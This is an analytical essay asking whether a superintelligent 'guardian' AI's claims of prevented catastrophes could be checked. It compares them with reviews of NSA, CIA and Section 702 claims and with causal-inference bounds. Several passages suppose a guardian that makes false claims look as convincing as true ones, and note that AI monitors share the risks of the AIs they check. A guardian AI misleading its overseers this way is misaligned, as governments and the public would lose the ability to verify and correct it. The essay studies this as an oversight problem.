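# Whether a superhuman guardian's counterfactual claims differ in kind from a spy agency's

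## The question and the argument for a difference in kind

A claim of prevention is a statement that some harm would have happened if the speaker had not acted. Suppose a national spy agency tells its government, "We stopped a pathogen release that would have killed ten million people," and a superintelligent AI with the job of protecting humanity tells the world's governments the same sentence. Both audiences have good reason to want to know whether it is true, since it will partly determine how much money, secrecy and power they think the speaker should have. Both will find it hard to check, because the deaths did not happen and the speaker holds most of the evidence.

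The question is whether a superhuman guardian's counterfactual claims are merely harder to check than a spy agency's. If they are, the familiar remedies (inspectors, declassification, bigger oversight budgets) would work once governments applied enough of them. But perhaps nobody could judge the AI's claims even with every record open. Then those remedies would not help, and people would need some other assurance before they gave an AI the job.

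### What a guardian is and why anyone would want one

A guardian here is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any human institution, whose job is to prevent catastrophes. Arguments for one usually start from a worry about technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers the possibility that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states acquire unprecedented powers of preventive policing and global governance. One of his examples is a biotechnology so powerful that a single malicious use could cause a pandemic that kills billions.

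Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not propose an AI guardian. In the surveillance system the paper sketches, AI sorts the camera feeds and human officers decide what to do. Bostrom also suggests that if easily made nuclear weapons had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The authorities could defend each of those 101 arrests by claiming it had averted a disaster, but the claim would be true only of the plotter's arrest.

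The AI researcher Goertzel (2011) came much closer to proposing a guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* The "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge number of robots, and prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission. Its preset goals would include handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years and avoiding actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.

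One of Goertzel's premises is that humans will increasingly be unable to monitor dangerous technology and prevent disasters. But people who cannot understand the dangers well enough to stop them may also be unable to understand the guardian's account of having stopped them. To explain how the Nanny could spot a dangerous rival technology, Goertzel pictures a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The analogy supports the guardian's competence, but it also implies that humans would be as poorly placed to check the guardian's work as the chimps are to check their supervisor's.

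*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) proposes a more restrained design. The AI would have authority only over a fixed domain, such as monitoring risks to human survival. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate would need renewal at regular intervals. Claims of prevention would matter most at renewal, because a government deciding whether to keep the guardian would want to know what it had prevented. The hope behind such designs also appears outside formal proposals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records five speakers who argue that advanced AI could neutralise threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

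### Lacking the facts and lacking the ability to use them

Like a spy agency, a guardian would have principals, the people or bodies it acts for and answers to. An agency's principals are ministers, the legislators on an oversight committee and ultimately the public, while a guardian's might be governments, or everybody.

The principals hear a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Part of it is ordinary history, namely that a laboratory had a culture in its freezer and officers raided the place. The rest is that without the raid, the plotters would have gone ahead, nobody else would have caught them first, the pathogen would have spread, and about ten million people would have died. Nobody can disclose a record of those events, because they never happened.

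Principals may be unable to judge a counterfactual claim because they lack facts. A spy agency knows what an informer told it and the committee does not. The agency can fix this information asymmetry by handing over the informer's reports. Principals may also have every report and still be unable to work out what the reports together imply. This difference in reasoning ability is a capability gap, which more reports do not close.

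In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how laypeople can judge specialists, and makes a related distinction between statements a novice understands but cannot assess for truth and statements a novice does not understand at all. A committee member can understand "the courier visited the laboratory on 4 March" without knowing whether it is true, but may not know what the words mean in a sentence about the receptor affinity of a modified virus. Goldman adds that novices are also poor judges of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Assessing a claim of prevention depends mostly on that judgment, because the conclusion is about something nobody saw.

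Two kinds of AI research bear on the capability gap. The first, scalable oversight, is the search for ways for weaker judges to supervise or check the work of more capable systems. The field has made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such methods in production. The second kind concerns honesty guarantees, which are advance assurances that a system reports what it believes, even on matters nobody can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as one that reports the agent's own best guess, so a system with such a guarantee could still be wrong.

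### What "unevaluable" means

A claim is unevaluable when the principals have no procedure that would tend to lead them to accept it if it is true and reject it if it is false. A procedure is anything they could do, from reading the files to commissioning a laboratory, with the resources they could commit if they made the matter a priority.

Probability makes the definition more precise. Let *a* be the chance that a review accepts the claim if it is true, and *b* the chance that it accepts the claim if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a favourable verdict multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *a*/*b*. Suppose the principals start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the agency really stopped a release. If their review accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, a favourable verdict should raise their confidence to about 79 per cent. If it accepts 90 per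 cent of both, their confidence should stay at 30 per cent, however detailed the report. A claim is unevaluable when *a* equals *b* for every review the principals could feasibly carry out. Because the speaker may influence what the reviewers see, *b* must allow for the most misleading case the speaker could put together.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, set a stricter standard for a person who questions a language model about a claim. They call a review certified if, within the person's budget, it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses, and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. A claim that misses this standard can still be evaluable, because a review that is only slightly more likely to accept truths than falsehoods gives the principals some information. The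 framework also excludes statements with no definite truth value, and it is not obvious that every statement about a world without the raid has one.

A claim is unevaluable if no review the principals could run would show whether it is true. Such a claim might still be true, and being unevaluable is different from being false, unproven or hard to check. If the culture in the freezer was brewer's yeast, the agency's claim is false, and a laboratory could quickly show that. Until somebody tests the culture, the claim is unproven, but next week's results may change that. The claim may also be hard to check because the tests would take a high-containment laboratory two years, but the results would still show whether it is true.

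Two cases differ in kind if a remedy that works in principle for one fails in principle for the other, however much effort anyone spends. The main remedy at issue is full disclosure, in which the principals receive every record and observation the claimant has. A guardian's claims could be unevaluable for the next ten years simply because nobody had good enough tools, but that would be a large difference of degree, since more effort could overcome it.

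Someone can be pessimistic about AI without making a claim that strong. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yet Yudkowsky grants that none of the difficulties in getting such an AI to do what people want would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He argues that people will get neither.

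### The argument

The argument for a difference in kind, reconstructed from points that several writers make separately, runs as follows.

1. Principals can judge a claim of prevention only by checking the evidence or by relying on a checker they have reason to trust.
2. For a spy agency's claim, disclosure to outsiders restores that ability.
3. For a guardian's claim it does not, because the principals cannot understand the evidence.
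4. The guardian can produce evidence that convinces them whether or not the claim is true.
5. No trustworthy checker of sufficient ability is available.

Therefore the guardian's claims of prevention are unevaluable and the agency's are not.

Premise 1 leaves out evidence about the speaker, which can make it seem too narrow. Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement among other experts, appraisals by third parties, their interests and biases, and their track records. The last two are evidence about the speaker, and Goldman thinks track records may be the best source. In his example, a layperson in 2000 could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Astronomers earn trust because people can eventually check their predictions in this way. Nobody can check in this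 way whether a prevented pathogen release would otherwise have happened, so a long list of claimed preventions is not a track record in Goldman's sense. A guardian could still build a track record on other subjects, so it is fair to ask of the premise whether trust earned there carries over to claimed preventions.

The agency case in premise 2 already contains a capability gap, since most legislators know no virology. They address this by giving an independent virologist access to the files and the freezer. Cleared outsiders have tested some real agencies' claims in much this way. It can work because the agency's analysts are human, and other people with the same training can redo their reasoning.

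Premise 3 denies that this carries over to the guardian. Suppose the guardian inferred the plot from faint correlations across a billion purchases and air samples, together with a model of how forty particular people would have behaved. Even if it disclosed everything, human minds could not follow its reasoning. Rost calls this difficulty incomprehensibility.

Even then, the principals would have some evidence, because people who cannot follow an argument can sometimes learn from how it goes. Goldman allows that an expert who rebuts every point, while the opponent rebuts none, probably knows more, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Premise 4 is the extreme case of this problem. If the guardian can make a false claim look exactly as good as a true one, then *b* equals *a*, and the principals' being convinced is no evidence that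 the claim is true.

The only remaining option is an outside checker, which premise 5 rules out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the legal scholars' objection that human monitors would be watching systems designed to improve on human performance. It adds that AI monitors are open to the same risks as the AIs they monitor. Even if a second AI could follow the guardian's reasoning, someone would have to establish that the second AI was trustworthy.

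The argument depends heavily on this last premise, because a trustworthy and sufficiently capable checker would make the principals' own lack of understanding as harmless as the committee's ignorance of virology.

### The case that it is all a matter of degree

On the rival view, each of these premises describes a matter of degree. Goldman notes that there are degrees of expertise and of being a novice. The guardian may not be very far ahead of humans. A later journal version of the Nanny proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, specifies only "mildly superhuman intelligence". Understanding is also partial. Zhang and colleagues consider arguments that the user could not have produced and look for conditions under which small checks on parts of an argument justify accepting the claim.

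Checkers of doubtful reliability are not new either. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may have interests of their own, and suggests that laypeople are often, if not mostly, in this situation already. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap, a quantity that can be plotted. Even Rost, who thinks very unequal ability undermines the usual checks on power, draws no sharp threshold and denies that the challenge is "unprecedented in kind".

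These points are good, but the fact that ability comes in degrees does not settle the matter for either side. The chance of successful oversight can decline smoothly and still become so low that no practical review separates true claims from false ones. The real disagreement is over whether more effort can always fix this. The rival view requires that, for a gap of any size, some amount of extra time, better tools or additional checkers would restore a usable difference between *a* and *b*, while the argument for a difference in kind requires a gap at which no amount would.

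An honesty guarantee may also avoid the whole argument, because it would give principals grounds to trust the claimant. Premise 1 mentions checking the evidence and trusting a checker, but omits this option. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that only estimates probabilities and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to yield a dangerous system. The proof does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, so principals who asked such a system about the pathogen would get only its best estimate of what would have happened.

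Simpler methods look less promising. Developers might reward true answers in training and hope the agent becomes honest in general, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* warns that it may still behave dishonestly outside the situations it trained on. This method is hard to apply to claims of prevention, because nobody knows which answers are true.

Anyone who proposes to build a guardian should provide some assurance of this sort anyway. *Nanny AI*, an entry on the LessWrong forum's wiki, reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny would require first solving most of the problem of making advanced AI safe. If developers had done so, the principals might need to evaluate only that solution and not the pathogen claim, and they could do this before the guardian made any claims.

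## What was found when spy agencies' claims were checked

Premise 2 is that disclosure to outsiders restores the principals' ability to judge a spy agency's claims about what it prevented. The United States has tested this several times. Since 2013, American officials have credited two surveillance programmes and one interrogation programme with stopping attacks, and each time people outside the agencies have read at least some of the secret files.

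### The 54 plots

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed two programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected bulk records of who Americans called and when, but not what they said. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), it compelled American companies to help it collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. Officials defended both programmes by citing attacks they said the programmes had prevented.

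ProPublica (2013), an investigative news organisation, traced how the claim grew. On 18 June the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the programmes had provided critical leads "to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events". A week later he gave an exact number, 54, but made a weaker claim, that in these cases the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" and had often helped to disrupt plots. At a conference in July he said that 42 of the 54 were plots and 12 were cases of material support for terrorism, such as sending money. But a slide from the same talk read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED".

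Politicians mostly repeated the slide's version. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that the programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. In August another congressman, James Lankford, said all 54 plots were inside the United States. In a companion graphic, *How the NSA's Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread*, ProPublica found that at least six members of Congress, three television networks and the New York Times had made similar statements.

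An intercept can contribute to understanding a plot by confirming a phone number that the police already have. Saying that it thwarted an attack implies that somebody was preparing one, that they would have carried it out, and that the intercept was needed to stop them. Nobody had offered evidence for these further claims when the wording changed.

The NSA gave Congress the full classified list of 54 cases. Senator Patrick Leahy read it and, at a hearing in October, asked Alexander whether he agreed that the 54 were not all plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States. Alexander answered "Yes". Leahy accepted that the surveillance had some value, but called the assertion that it had thwarted 54 plots "plainly wrong". Part of that conclusion could be reached without the classified list, because Alexander's own figures from July showed that 12 of the cases were not plots.

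The NSA publicly identified four of the cases, so journalists could compare its account with court records and other sources. Each comparison raised a different doubt about the NSA's claims.

An FBI official said surveillance had helped detect early plotting to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. Prosecutors never charged anybody with planning that attack, and there may have been no attack to prevent. According to the Kansas City Star, one of the alleged plotters had written a short report using the kind of information found in tourist brochures, and his contact in Yemen tore it up.

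David Headley helped plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks and later plotted against a Danish newspaper. Officials said NSA surveillance had helped stop the newspaper plot, but ProPublica concluded that a tip from British intelligence had led the authorities to him.

The NSA had a better case with Najibullah Zazi, who plotted to bomb the New York subway in 2009. It had intercepted an email to the account of a known al-Qaeda figure, which allowed the authorities to identify him. But the Associated Press pointed out that the FBI already monitored such accounts under older powers. The interception may have been very important, but it might have happened without the new law.

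The NSA credited its surveillance with the dominant role in only one person's case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver. He had sent $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab and had not planned an attack. Senator Ron Wyden argued that the government could have obtained the relevant phone records with a court order.

### Two verdicts from the same board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported on the telephone records programme in January 2014 after receiving classified briefings and documents. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". It also knew of no case in which the programme had directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack.

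The board thought the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect in seven years, Moalin, and saw reason to think the FBI might have found him anyway. It accepted that the records had been useful in other ways, such as showing that a foreign plot had no American connection, but found that they mostly duplicated what the FBI was already collecting. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the recommendation to end the programme and thought the majority had measured its value too narrowly.

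In July 2014 the same board published a much more favourable report on Section 702. It had reviewed around 50 counterterrorism cases. In about 30 of them, the government first learned of an unknown operative or plot from Section 702 information, and in about 20 the information supported an existing investigation. Most of the cases concerned people and plots outside the United States.

These two verdicts are probably the best evidence for premise 2. A review that accepts or rejects every claim is uninformative, but the board had similar access both times and reached very different conclusions, so its members were at least responding to something in the files. This does not prove they were right, since nobody has an independent list of real preventions to compare with theirs.

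*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a report by the think tank New America, covers 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism since the attacks of 11 September 2001 and whom al-Qaeda or similar groups had recruited or inspired. Its researchers used court records and press reports, rather than secret files, to find out what had started each investigation. The telephone records programme had an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the cases. Section 702 surveillance played a role in 4.4 per cent, and NSA surveillance under an authority the researchers could not identify played a role in 1.3 per cent. Informants, tips from communities and targeted intelligence operations had started most of the investigations.

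The researchers could not tell how the investigation had begun for 62 of the 225 people, or 28 per cent. If the NSA had secretly started all of those investigations, its share would rise from 7.5 per cent to about 35 per cent. The sample also covers only people charged in the United States, while 41 of the NSA's 54 cases had no American connection. The percentages are therefore good evidence against the claim that bulk phone records were catching terrorists at home, but weak evidence about plots abroad.

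New America's most useful finding may be that, after the NSA linked Moalin to a number in Somalia, the FBI waited two months before it began an investigation and tapped his phone. The government justified holding everyone's phone records by saying that investigators could connect a foreign number to an American one faster, without first going through the usual legal steps. The reason for the FBI's delay is unclear, but the one case in which the NSA claimed a dominant role did not show that speed had mattered.

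### The CIA's interrogation programme

The CIA made stronger claims for its interrogation programme. After September 2001 it held suspected al-Qaeda members in secret prisons and subjected some to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding and long periods without sleep. It told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that these techniques had produced life-saving intelligence that was not otherwise available.

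In December 2014, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published a summary of its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*. The committee's staff had spent several years reading more than six million pages of CIA records. For 20 of the successes that the CIA had cited most often and most prominently, they worked out where the crucial information came from and when it arrived.

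The committee found the CIA's account wrong in fundamental respects in all 20 cases. In some, the success had no connection with anything a detainee said during or after the techniques. In the rest, the government already had the information from other sources, or the detainee had provided it before the techniques began.

The case of Jose Padilla shows what kind of skill this took. Padilla was an American whom the CIA described as plotting to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb". The CIA attributed his capture to the enhanced interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, a detainee in its custody. The records gave the following order of events:

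- In late March 2002, Pakistani and American officers captured Abu Zubaydah.
- Around 21 April, he told FBI agents about two men who had proposed the bomb plot. He did not know their real names, but American officials in Pakistan had already reported Padilla's suspicious travel.
- On 8 May, the FBI arrested Padilla in Chicago.
- In August, the CIA began using its enhanced techniques on Abu Zubaydah.

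The CIA's actions in August cannot have caused an arrest in May. The staff needed clearance to see the documents and a lot of patience to find the relevant ones, but the result is easy to follow because it depends only on the order of the dates. They also examined the plot and found that Padilla's ideas about building a bomb came from a satirical article, which advised readers to enrich uranium by swinging it around their heads in a bucket.

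In its June 2013 reply to the committee, the CIA conceded that some of its statements about the programme's effectiveness had been inaccurate or imprecise. It also conceded that it had kept citing the dirty bomb plot until 2007, although it had concluded early on that the plan would not work. It still maintained that the detainees had provided intelligence that helped stop attacks and save lives.

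The committee's Republicans, who had withdrawn from the investigation in 2009, published a dissent. They objected that the staff had interviewed none of the CIA officers involved, and they disputed the staff's reading of several cases. In the Padilla case, they argued that interrogators had already kept Abu Zubaydah awake for most of the five days before he talked about the plot. Sleep deprivation later became one of the enhanced techniques. Nobody disputed the dates, but whether he talked "before the techniques" depends on whether keeping him awake in April counts as using one of them.

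The disagreement over the search for Osama bin Laden was harder to resolve. The CIA found him through his courier, and the committee concluded that the most accurate information about the courier from any CIA detainee came from Hassan Ghul, before the CIA used its techniques on him. The CIA answered that Ghul became more concrete and less speculative afterwards. Both sides had the transcripts but disagreed about how much the later details added. The CIA said it was impossible to know in hindsight whether it could have obtained the same information without the techniques.

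At a press conference on 11 December 2014, John Brennan, the CIA's director, repeated that the programme had produced useful intelligence. But he said the agency had not concluded that it obtained that intelligence because of the techniques, and that the cause-and-effect relationship was "in my view, unknowable".

Brennan's position was a retreat, because the CIA had spent years telling the officials it answered to that the techniques worked, which it could not have known if he was right. But on the narrow point he seems to have been right. The files can show that interrogators waterboarded a detainee on Monday and that he spoke on Tuesday, but not what he would have said if they had questioned him without force.

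Most of the committee's objections to the 20 examples rested on the CIA's own records, which showed that the information had arrived before the harsh interrogation or that another source had already supplied it. Brennan's remark does not answer these objections, because they do not depend on what a detainee might have said under gentler questioning.

### Section 702 comes up for renewal

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date to force itself to review the programme periodically, much as Rost proposes for a guardian's mandate. One such deadline fell in April 2026, and the agencies and their overseers again had to explain what the surveillance had achieved.

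PCLOB's staff published their *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* on 2 April 2026. It describes the programme as highly valuable and concludes that "The country is safer with it than without it." The staff note that 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's daily intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information in 2025, up from 59 per cent a year earlier.

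The 63 per cent measures how often information from Section 702 appeared in the articles. An article would presumably count whether Section 702 had supplied its central finding or only a detail that an informer had also reported. To learn what the president would otherwise have missed, somebody would have to go through the articles and work out which could still have been written without that information, much as the Senate staff went through the CIA's 20 cases. The figure also comes from the agencies themselves. It had appeared two weeks earlier in the US Intelligence Community's *FISA 702* (2026), a fact sheet that called the programme "indispensable".

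PCLOB's staff held briefings with the agencies, received many classified documents and sent rounds of follow-up questions. They also gave the government a more detailed, classified version of the report. But the footnotes for many of the published success stories cite "vignettes" that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had supplied in February. The public cannot tell from the footnotes how far the staff tested those accounts against the original records.

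Critics also questioned the independence of the reviewer, PCLOB, which normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. By 2026 it had one, the Republican Beth Williams, because President Trump had removed the three Democrats the year before. The staff acknowledge that no quorum voted on the report. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* reported the objections. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said the board no longer had the multiple members or the independence it was supposed to have. Senator Wyden urged people not to "fall for it". A board spokesperson replied that the board was following rules that a full quorum had adopted in October 2024.

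The objection affects how much weight the verdict deserves but does not show that the verdict is wrong. The staff present "safer with it than without it" as a continuing assessment and cite the board's 2023 report, from when all five seats were filled. A reader who trusted the earlier board has some reason to believe the statement. The 2026 report is weaker evidence, because a reader cannot easily tell whether the smaller board would have published an unfavourable answer.

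### The concert in Vienna

One of the vignettes described an attack on "a high-profile concert in Europe", inspired by the Islamic State group, that Section 702 had helped to "discover and thwart". A week later, the CIA declassified the information that Section 702 had helped to thwart an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in Austria in 2024, as Savage and Barnes (2026) reported for the New York Times. The administration was lobbying Congress at the time to extend the law without changes.

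The plot to attack a Taylor Swift concert was real: an Austrian defendant pleaded guilty to planning it and a court convicted him, according to KSL's *Would-be Taylor Swift concert attacker loses privacy case against Disney*. This claim is therefore better supported than the one about the New York Stock Exchange, but the conviction doesn't show how much Section 702 contributed to the arrests.

The CIA had said that the surveillance "helped thwart" the attack. Within two months, the wording had changed much as it did in 2013. IBTimes UK titled its June report *The Spy Law That Stopped a Taylor Swift Concert Attack* (2026).

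In November David Barnea, a former head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, said that Mossad had also played an important part in foiling the plot. *Mossad in Verhinderung von Swift-Anschlag involviert* (News.at, 2026) reports that, by his account, the first warning came from Austria and Mossad's analysis then helped bring about the arrests.

The CIA and Mossad can both be telling the truth, since several agencies can help with one case. But if Barnea is right about the first warning, it is less clear what the US discovered through Section 702, and whether the Austrian police would have made the arrests without it. Somebody with access to all three countries' files could settle who knew what first, but no public review has done so.

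### Why the lapse of June 2026 tested nothing

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. This looks like a natural experiment, because officials had said the country was safer with the programme than without it, and the programme now seemed to have ended.

The Congressional Research Service explained in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) that existing court orders and directives under Section 702 remain in force until they expire. A special court had approved another year of surveillance in March. Companies that received a directive still had to comply, and the government could still ask the court to compel them, as it had done with Yahoo when a predecessor law lapsed in 2008.

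Collection continued after Section 702 expired. A few days later, Senator Mark Warner said that telecommunications companies were "so far" still allowing the surveillance, according to *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse* (Reilly and Tiron, 2026). Any slowdown by individual companies might have deprived the agencies of some intelligence, but there is no public sign of a general interruption. Neither a quiet summer nor an attack would therefore have shown whether the country needs Section 702.

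Reilly and Tiron also report that in the week of the lapse, the FBI announced the arrest of several people over a plot against a sporting event at the White House. The lead had come from a suspect's relative. The case shows that surveillance is one of several ways to find a plot. Opponents of Section 702 could not fairly conclude much more from it, because the surveillance was still running and one case cannot show what the surveillance would have missed.

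On 6 June, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose information about without the law, and to look for other ways of collecting it. A list written before collection stopped would allow a better test, because a cleared reviewer could later compare it with what the agencies had actually lost.

A month after the law expired, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found that Congress felt less urgency to renew it. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director wrote to Congress that further delay would put lives at risk. Some supporters hoped to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected the new Congress to pass "a very different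 702", as Baratta reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Wyden and other critics were holding out for major reforms, and one of their main aims was to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages.

By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702. On 4 December *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the community site anoni.net, still described the law as lapsed and collection as continuing. Sledge notes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that the existing authorisation runs until 17 March 2027. Programmatic collection would have to stop then unless Congress acts or the government finds another legal basis. Even a stop might not show whether the collection had prevented attacks, since large attacks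 are rare and a year without one can be luck.

### How much of premise 2 survives

Leahy exposed false claims by reading a list, the Senate staff by comparing dates and looking for earlier reports of the same facts, and the journalists by asking who had provided the first tip. They were not better intelligence analysts than the people who made the claims. These cases support the part of premise 2 that matters most for the comparison with a guardian, which is that access to the records can be enough for people of ordinary ability to discover that an agency's claim misdescribes what happened.

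An agency's claims can be checked only if the relevant records exist. Savage and Barnes describe an FBI tool that let analysts view the messages of particular people who had been in contact with a surveillance target. The system did not log these views as searches for Americans' information, so the published totals were wrong, and nobody could audit them later, even with access to every file. PCLOB's staff thought the risk to privacy had probably been minimal.

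Access is also of limited use if the public cannot trust the person who has it. Most people will never read the classified list of 54 cases or the full Senate study, so they rely on a reviewer to look at the evidence and report back. In 2014 the reviewer was a board that had recently told the government one of its programmes was nearly useless against terrorism. A favourable report in 2026, when the board had one member, was weaker evidence, although the staff may have read just as carefully.

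Reviewers with good access and no obvious bias could not settle whether the FBI would have found Moalin without the phone records, or whether Ghul would have said as much if nobody had mistreated him. They could offer only informed opinions on these questions.

So premise 2 is too strong as it stands, because disclosure restores part of the principals' ability to judge. A rough calculation shows that even a partial check can be useful. Suppose, as before, that the principals start out 30 per cent confident in a claim, and that reviewers with full access reject 80 per cent of false claims, because they get the history wrong, and never reject a true one. The principals' confidence in a claim that passes should then rise to about 68 per cent. This is a large improvement, but much of the remaining doubt is about what would have happened otherwise, and rereading the same files will not remove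 it.

This lowers the standard for judging a guardian. The CIA's records left some counterfactuals open, so it would be unfair to call the guardian's claims different in kind merely because full disclosure did the same. The difference would have to lie in the checks that worked on the agencies, such as finding that the arrest came in May and the interrogation in August. If people could still make such checks on a guardian's records, they could catch at least some of its false claims.

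## What no amount of disclosure settles about a prevented event

Reviewers who had the CIA's transcripts still could not say how much Hassan Ghul would have revealed if nobody had mistreated him. Every claim of prevention has a similar gap that more records cannot fill. The gap comes from counterfactuals themselves, so a judge far more intelligent than any human would face it too.

### Why nobody observes the unprotected outcome

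Officers can raid the laboratory with the pathogen in its freezer or leave it alone, but they see only the outcome of the choice they make. The claimant never observed the other outcome, so it has nothing to disclose about it.

Medicine has the same problem. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) describes a hypothetical trial in which a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy, but the trial cannot establish whether the medicine is the reason. If it helps two in three children and harms the rest, it certainly helped Ann. If it helps one in three and has no effect on the rest, there is only a 50 per cent chance that it helped her, because half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway. The trial would have the same results in both cases, however many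 children took part.

So a trial can show that a treatment works without showing whom it worked for. An agency's claim that it reduces attacks is the kind a trial can test, but its claim that it stopped a particular attack is like the claim about Ann.

### How likely a single claim is to be true

Suppose an agency faces 200 similar threats and picks 100 at random to act on. Attacks follow 20 of the 100 threats it leaves alone and 5 of the 100 it acts on. Real samples of this size would have some statistical error, but assume these are the true rates.

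Of the 100 threats the agency acted on, 95 led to no attack, and it could claim a prevention for each. Because it chose the threats at random, about 20 of the 100 would have become attacks if it had done nothing. The number it prevented depends on what caused the 5 attacks that did happen. All 5 may have been coming anyway, or the agency may have provoked them, for example by raiding a harmless group that then wanted revenge.

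| Among the 100 threats acted on | Fewest preventions | Most preventions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that were coming and that the agency stopped | 15 | 20 |
| Attacks that were coming and happened anyway | 5 | 0 |
| Attacks that the agency provoked | 0 | 5 |
| Threats that would have stayed quiet anyway and did | 80 | 75 |
| All quiet cases | 95 | 95 |

Between 15 and 20 of the 95 quiet cases were real preventions. Without further evidence, any one claim therefore has a 16 to 21 per cent chance of being true.

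Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general rule. They use a quantity that Pearl had defined earlier, the probability of necessity: given that somebody acted and a certain outcome followed, it is the probability that the outcome would not have followed without the action. Here the outcome is quiet, so the probability of necessity is the chance that a claim of prevention is true. Let *q*₁ be the share of threats that stay quiet when the agency acts, and *q*₀ the share that stay quiet when it does not. If the agency chose at random and acting helps on average, the probability of necessity (PN) satisfies

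(*q*₁ − *q*₀) / *q*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*q*₁, 1 − *q*₀) / *q*₁.

With *q*₁ = 0.95 and *q*₀ = 0.80, the range runs from 0.15/0.95, or 15.8 per cent, to 0.20/0.95, or 21.1 per cent. If the principals knew that acting never provokes an attack (an assumption called monotonicity), the answer would be exactly 15.8 per cent. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow the range without adding assumptions. A superintelligence with only these 200 results would have to give the same answer as a competent statistician.

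The same figures are excellent evidence that the agency as a whole works. It cut attacks by three quarters, which may be all a government needs to know when deciding whether to renew its budget. But if the agency issued a press release claiming a prevented attack for each of the 95 quiet cases, at least 75 would be false. Brennan's word "unknowable" fits single cases like these much better than it fits a whole programme.

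Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm, because the exposure is then more likely than not to have caused it. To meet that standard, the agency would have to more than double the chance that no attack happens. If 95 per cent of threats end without an attack when it acts, fewer than 47.5 per cent could do so when it does not. So statistics alone can support a claim that the agency prevented a particular attack only if most threats of that kind lead to attacks when ignored.

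### When the agency chooses its cases

Agencies act on the threats that look dangerous, so simply comparing those threats with the ones they ignore is misleading. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) give an example from health policy in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters may correctly predict higher mortality if a government adopts a measure that works, because governments may adopt it only when mortality is already high. Similarly, an effective agency could see more attacks among the threats it acts on than among the rest.

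If the principals have only the agency's ordinary records and make no assumptions about how it chose, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. But Tian and Pearl show that such records become useful when combined with an experiment.

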